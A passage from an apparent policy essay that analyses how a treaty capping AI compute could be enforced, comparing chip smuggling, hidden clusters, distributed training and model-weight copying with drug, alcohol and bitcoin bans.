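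One reply is that governments have controlled nuclear technology for decades without becoming police states. International inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and the United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Another is that there are few large computing sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Putting two resident inspectors at each would take about 700 to 2,700 people, far fewer than the police force of a single large city.

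Covering smaller data centres would take many more inspectors. The same source estimates that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which would need 20,000 to 60,000 inspectors at that rate. Many data centres have no AI chips and would need only one visit. But clusters of 16 H100-equivalents use much less than 0.1 megawatts, so there could be many more sites to check. Even so, the scale would be closer to that of a licensing system, such as the American one for controlled drugs, than to that of a police state.

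The nuclear comparison is weaker for research. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the main test case in 1979. Governments also controlled most nuclear weapons work from the start, whereas AI research is spread across companies and universities. Interviewing people about their ideas and tracking their jobs is more intrusive than counting chips, and Barnett's objection applies most strongly to this part of the draft.

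Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse some of these powers, and propose narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but people who doubt it is coming would have less reason to accept the surveillance.

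Belrose's warning fits what happened under American alcohol prohibition, which drove production underground. But an underground AI project would be at a serious disadvantage because it couldn't openly hire staff, rent computing power or raise money. Belrose's concern is strongest if important countries stay outside the treaty, since researchers could then move there and work openly, as many of China's bitcoin miners did.

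Enforcement could also drift towards the people who are easiest to catch, as drug enforcement has towards users. Under the AI draft, authorities would start monitoring the largest sites within days, then spend up to two years looking for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. Many of the owners would probably be start-ups and university groups. Hobbyists would mostly be safe, because very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, but Scher and colleagues expect that governments might have to lower the limit to eight.

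## Which features of AI compute help or hinder a black market

A treaty limit on compute would give people a profit motive to break it, as earlier bans did, but AI chips differ from drugs in ways that affect policing. The table compares AI chips with three other targets of bans.

| | Cocaine and heroin | Drug precursors | Bitcoin mining | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Farmers and small laboratories in many countries | Chemical companies, sometimes few and sometimes very many | Anyone with the machines and cheap power | One main manufacturer, supplied by three memory makers |
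| Secret production | Easy | Possible for some chemicals | Easy on a small scale | Infeasible today |
| Lawful uses | Medicine | Medicines, plastics, textiles | Legal in most countries | Nearly all current uses |
| After one use | Gone | Gone | The machine keeps working | The chip keeps working |
| Main buyers | Individuals, many of them dependent | Illegal laboratories | Companies and individuals | Companies |
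| What gives it away | Crops are visible from the air, laboratories rarely are | Trade records | Electricity and heat | Electricity, heat and sales records |
| Enforcement record | Prices fell while American punishment rose | 14 of 37 measures effective | China's share fell from half to about 14 per cent | Perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China |

### Factories that nobody can hide

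A cocaine trafficker who loses a supplier can find another, but nearly all AI chips come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC relies on memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron and on chip-printing machines from ASML, one model of which weighs 165 tons, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert factory for the best AI chips today. If a treaty's threshold were low enough that people could violate it with much cruder chips, somebody might manage to hide a factory, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the computing sites it supplied.

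New technology is unlikely to change this soon. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett who criticised an indefinite pause.)

Inspectors could target AI chips more precisely at plants that make high-bandwidth memory or do advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, than at plants that make processors. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, by value. They used only about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor production, because most of it goes into phones, PCs and other devices. Halting memory or packaging plants would therefore stop AI chip production with much less disruption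 to other products.

Controls on finished chips can also push the black market towards their components. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers, for roughly $1.4 billion, in December 2024, just before new American controls ended those sales. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks in all, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the chip maker Huawei. That was enough for one or two million of Huawei's chips, and smugglers brought in more stacks afterwards. Governments and companies that saw a compute treaty coming could stockpile too, and negotiations would probably give them years to do it.

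Scher and colleagues suggest banning the production of new AI chips if governments can't track them well enough. Inspectors would still have to check that factories made only other kinds of chip, and the world would lose the new chips' lawful uses.

### Buyers and staff with something to lose

Peter Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. It also requires a large power supply and engineers who know how to run the training. Few people can advance the most capable models, so colleagues might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project. Retail drug gangs, by contrast, can easily replace their street sellers.

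The buyers are also easier to threaten than drug users, because companies have bank accounts, foreign customers and executives who fear prison. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, which carries a Reuters report, says that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions.

But the same companies keep using the hardware. Buyers who can't afford a B300 server can rent one for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's Forbidden Fruit*. A year's rent at that rate is 2.28 million yuan, about a third of the 7 million yuan purchase price given in the same report. Fear of sanctions therefore seems to have changed who owns the chips more than it has reduced demand for them. The owners are presumably firms that sanctions would hurt less.

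### What makes chips attractive to smugglers

AI servers are valuable for their weight. If a B300 server weighs about 140 kilograms and sells for $1.1 million in China, it is worth about $8,000 a kilogram, less than half the wholesale price of cocaine in Los Angeles. Unlike cocaine, a server can be shipped openly as ordinary electronics if its paperwork is convincing, and it is worth just as much to the next owner.

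A treaty would also begin with a large stock of existing chips that the authorities would have to trace. Epoch AI hasn't traced 4.5 million chips to a named owner. About 1.1 million of these are in its total for China, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Most are probably in lawful use. Alcohol and drug bans also began with existing stocks, but those shrank as people consumed them, whereas chips can be used repeatedly.

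Forbidden uses of AI chips are hard to recognise because a chip training a banned model looks the same from outside as one doing lawful work, such as answering customers' questions. Inspectors therefore need records or measurements of what a chip is doing. They also need to identify each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a determined cheat can defeat ordinary serial numbers, as allegedly happened with the stickers in the Supermicro case. It estimates that chips with a secure built-in identity are one to three years away, and tamper-proof chips one to five. Chips sold before then would need other checks.

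Expected profits could also be far larger than in the drug trade. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough to buy 1,000 H100s about every seven and a half hours at their launch price of $34,000 each. Anthropic is a lawful company under close scrutiny and therefore an unlikely customer for smugglers, but its spending suggests how much compute is worth to a firm that expects to sell the resulting AI. A doubling of the price wouldn't deter such a firm, so demand might be quite inelastic. A ban on selling the resulting models would reduce the commercial reward but do little to deter a government or group that wanted the model for itself.

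### What resale prices imply about smugglers' losses

Smuggled chips have typically resold in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The break-even formula turns this into a limit on how many shipments sellers expect to lose. With P for the resale price, c for the cost of supply, F for the penalty and p for the chance of losing a shipment, rearranging it gives:

p = (P − c) / (P + F)

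If smugglers pay the list price, have no other costs and face no penalty except losing the goods, they break even when the share of chips they lose, p, equals the mark-up divided by the resale price. With the list price set at 1, p is 0.5 / 1.5, or a third, for chips resold at 1.5, and 1 / 2, or half, for chips resold at 2.

The true rate must be lower if the mark-up also pays for anything else, such as brokers, false paperwork or the risk of prison. The table shows how quickly the figure falls:

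| What the mark-up has to cover | Resale at 1.5 times list price | Resale at 2 times list price |
|---|---|---|
| Lost shipments only | 33% | 50% |
| Lost shipments and a penalty equal to the list price | 20% | 33% |
| The same, plus brokers and transport at 20% of the list price | 12% | 27% |

Scarcity can also raise the price without any change in risk, and recent prices suggest that it has. In late 2025 a B300 server sold for about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000) in China and about $500,000 in America. At that mark-up, a smuggler could lose at most one server in eight and still break even. By April 2026 the price was about $1 million in China and $550,000 in America (The Next Web, 2026, citing Reuters), which raised the break-even loss rate to 45 per cent. The Financial Times found a wider gap, reported in TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* as $1.1 million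 against $400,000, which would put the rate at 64 per cent.

Smugglers are unlikely to have gone from losing at most one server in eight to losing nearly two in three within several months. Arrests had closed some supply routes while Chinese demand kept growing, so buyers probably bid up the price of the servers that still got through. If so, the successful smugglers made large profits, which would attract new smugglers.

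The calculation does not give an upper limit if smugglers get chips for less than the list price, or if they undercharge for their risks, as Caulkins and MacCoun suspect drug dealers do. A smuggler who paid 80 per cent of the list price could lose 47 per cent of shipments and still break even by reselling the rest at 1.5 times the list price. Expected losses also differ from the detection rate, because investigators often discover a scheme only after the buyer has the chips. They could therefore detect a quarter of the trade and stop very little of it.

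As with cocaine, the risk of prison adds little to the price when each smuggler handles a lot of goods. A broker who moves 100 servers and wants $5 million for taking that risk needs to add only $50,000 to the price of each, about a tenth of what it sells for in America. Longer prison sentences would therefore raise a small dealer's prices far more than those of a large scheme like the one alleged at Supermicro.

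### How many sites the smuggled chips would fill

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If all of them were in hidden clusters, the number of clusters would depend on the size of each. The third column below uses the low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval for that total.

| Chips per site (H100-equivalents) | Sites at the central estimate | Sites across the interval | Power per site |
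|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 66 | 29 to 160 | 10 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 660 | 290 to 1,600 | 1 megawatt |
| 100 | 6,600 | 2,900 to 16,000 | 100 kilowatts |
| 16 | 41,250 | about 18,000 to 100,000 | 16 kilowatts |

If a treaty covered only sites with 10,000 or more chips, police would be looking for several dozen large buildings. With a limit of 16 chips, they could be looking for about 41,000 sites, many no bigger than an office server room. Malaysian authorities found about 200 illegal bitcoin mines a month, and at that rate finding 41,000 sites would take about 17 years.

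These figures are not forecasts, because real owners wouldn't divide their chips so evenly and the chips are currently legal to own in China. Larger companies probably hold a good share of them in large clusters, which would reduce the number of sites.

Missing a large site would also matter much more than missing a small one. If police found 90 per cent of the 66 large sites, about seven would remain, and each could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. If they found 90 per cent of the small sites, about 4,000 would remain, but each would need two years for the same run. A treaty could tolerate quite a few missed clusters of 16 as long as they worked separately and dangerous models still took that much computing, though both conditions may weaken over time.

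### How long hidden chips would last

A ban on new chips would work slowly if the old ones kept running. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a study by Meta that found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent, and some investors expect the chips to last only two or three years. Goedecke collects evidence against that estimate in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. In the best-cooled part of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, over 95 per cent of the processors survived three years. Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

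At a loss of 9 per cent a year, 660,000 hidden H100-equivalents would shrink to about 412,000 after five years. At Titan's rate, about 606,000 would be left. The faster rate may overstate the loss, since a fault that stops a training job doesn't always destroy the chip, but modern chips do run hotter than Titan's. At either rate, most of the stock would still work after five years, so governments would have to support a treaty for longer than that to outlast it.

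Chip failures would be harder to deal with at a hidden site than at a lawful one, because the owner could hardly return broken chips to Nvidia. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which analysed two and a half years of errors on an American research supercomputer, projects that large systems need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cope with such errors. On that estimate, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would need 500 to 2,000 spares, or a repairer who would keep the site secret.

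Chips usually become outdated before they break. Epoch AI found that the median AI chip was used in the largest training runs for 3.9 years after its release. An analyst quoted by Gulf News expects chips to lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value in three to four years, because newer ones do much more work.

If a ban keeps out newer chips, old ones can become more valuable. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers with five-year-old A100 chips roughly tripled in price in China within months, to as much as $82,000. Some companies there were also modifying gaming processors to run AI. A government that bought old chips before a treaty took effect would probably pay much less than one that waited until they were scarce.

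### Chinese chips as a second source

TSMC's dominance depends partly on how far China gets in building its own supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing capacity of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will ship, but more than smugglers are thought to have brought into China by the end of 2025.

Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's chip production. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips contain high-bandwidth memory made in China, and the stockpile of foreign memory should run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei could make around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it might make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

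These numbers are small next to Nvidia's, but they matter for enforcing a treaty, because a million H100-equivalents would fill 100 sites of 10,000 each. If China joined the treaty, inspectors would have more factories to watch, though still only a few. If it stayed out, foreign buyers could turn to China for chips outside the treaty, and smugglers would have a supplier whose government had no duty to stop them.

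Huawei's chips have drawbacks for a secret project. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and a 170-megawatt power supply for computing, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. An H100 needs roughly half that, so a hidden site with Huawei's chips would use about twice the electricity and give off about twice the heat for the same capacity. The software is also harder to work with. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Others may be doing better. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses Meituan's announcement that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

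### The same ability from less computing

A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models each year, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Researchers measure this progress by comparing how much computing an old method and a new one need to reach the same performance. If the old method takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the new one takes 10^24, the efficiency gain is threefold.

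Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, gives a central estimate of six times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60 times, based on the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, though this figure depends on subjective weights for the levels.

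The table applies these rates to Grok 4, whose training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The last column shows when training a model of the same ability would fit under the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^26 | 9.0 |
| 3 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 1.4 × 10^25 | 3.5 |
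| 60 times | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.5 |

The estimates of how fast others catch up are probably the most relevant to policing, since a secret developer would be happy to match an existing model. If the highest estimate is right, the ceiling would stop protecting against Grok 4's successors almost as soon as governments had finished registering chips. Even at the slowest rate, governments would have less than a decade. Lowering the ceiling would help for a time, but it would also cover smaller sites, which are harder to find.

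These rates come from years when well-funded companies experimented freely, and they might not continue under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. If a method saves nine tenths of the computing in a huge run but only half in a small one, people restricted to small runs gain much less from it.

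That is a good reason to expect progress to slow under a strict cap, but not to stop. A run of 10^24 FLOP is large by the standards of those years, so an evader would already have many of the gains. There may also be methods that work well at small scale, which large companies have had little reason to look for. If AI systems can do the research themselves, limits on what human researchers may study would matter much less.

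### Whether bans breed potency

Critics of drug prohibition often argue that bans make drugs stronger. A smuggler's costs depend largely on how bulky the goods are, so the strongest form is the cheapest to supply. If smuggling a litre of any drink costs $100 in transport and risk, smuggling a litre of pure alcohol costs $2,000 as beer (5 per cent alcohol) but $250 as spirits (40 per cent). American drinkers turned from beer towards spirits under Prohibition, and traffickers could later replace a large load of heroin with a tiny parcel of fentanyl.

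Some opponents of a halt to AI expect something similar with algorithms. If chips become scarce and dangerous to own, developers have more reason to find methods that need fewer of them. Those methods could then spread to people with ordinary computers, whom nobody could police. China offers some support for this. Epoch AI thinks chip scarcity gives AI companies there a strong incentive to get the most out of their hardware.

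The parallel is weaker than it looks, because lawful AI companies already have a strong incentive to save computing, whereas lawful brewers had no particular wish to make beer as strong as whisky. Chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown. Efficiency has improved severalfold each year without any ban, so scarcity would only strengthen an existing incentive.

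Bootleggers and drug traffickers also didn't have to invent their products. Distilling was centuries old, and chemists had made fentanyl decades before it took over the heroin trade. An AI developer would have to discover a more efficient algorithm, which takes skilled people and usually a lot of experiments on the chips that the ban makes scarce. An underground group would also have to do this without a large research community to learn from. A ban could therefore increase the reward for efficient methods and still slow their discovery.

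The argument is more convincing against a ban that covers chips but not research. University groups and companies could then work openly on smaller training runs, and anyone could use what they published. A developer with a better algorithm could legally stay below the threshold, so the closer comparison may be with drug makers who switch to a chemical that the law doesn't list. The research ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to close this gap.

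### Training across many small sites

Chips that train a model together normally exchange results constantly, so companies put them in one building with very fast connections. Newer methods let chips at different sites work longer between updates. Bitcoin miners have always been able to spread their machines across sites because the machines hardly need to communicate. Peter Barnett notes that both leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on distributed training.

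If methods for training across separate clusters become good enough, the limit on cluster size will lose much of its value. A single cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to do 10^24 FLOP. Working together perfectly, 100 such clusters would need about a week, or two weeks if slow connections wasted half their computing capacity. None of the clusters would be large enough to require registration under the draft treaty, although the training run itself would be illegal.

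Authorities could respond by lowering the limit again, or by capping the total memory an unregistered cluster may have. They could also ask internet providers to look for the regular bursts of data that the sites exchange, though Barnett warns that a competent group might disguise this traffic. Running 100 sites is also risky for the group because it requires more accomplices and chip deliveries, and police who seize one machine may find the addresses of the others on it.

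### Models that can be copied

Controlling a trained model is a different problem from controlling chips, because the model is a file of numbers called *weights*. Barnett puts the size of the best openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running a model may also take only a few chips, even if training it took tens of thousands.

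A black market in model weights would be very different from the drug trade. Unlike a cocaine dealer, someone who sells a copy of a model keeps the original, and every buyer can become a supplier. With many possible sellers and almost no production cost, the price would soon fall towards zero. Some people might give the files away, as they do with pirated films, and a risk premium can't keep prices high when some suppliers charge nothing.

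Seizing every copy of a model's weights would be nearly impossible. Training leaves many copies on different machines, because developers save the model repeatedly in case something fails. Barnett says nobody yet knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. If the weights had reached only a few people, police might stop the spread, but they couldn't be sure they had succeeded. Governments would then have to watch every cluster able to run the model, including small ones that a limit on training could safely have ignored.
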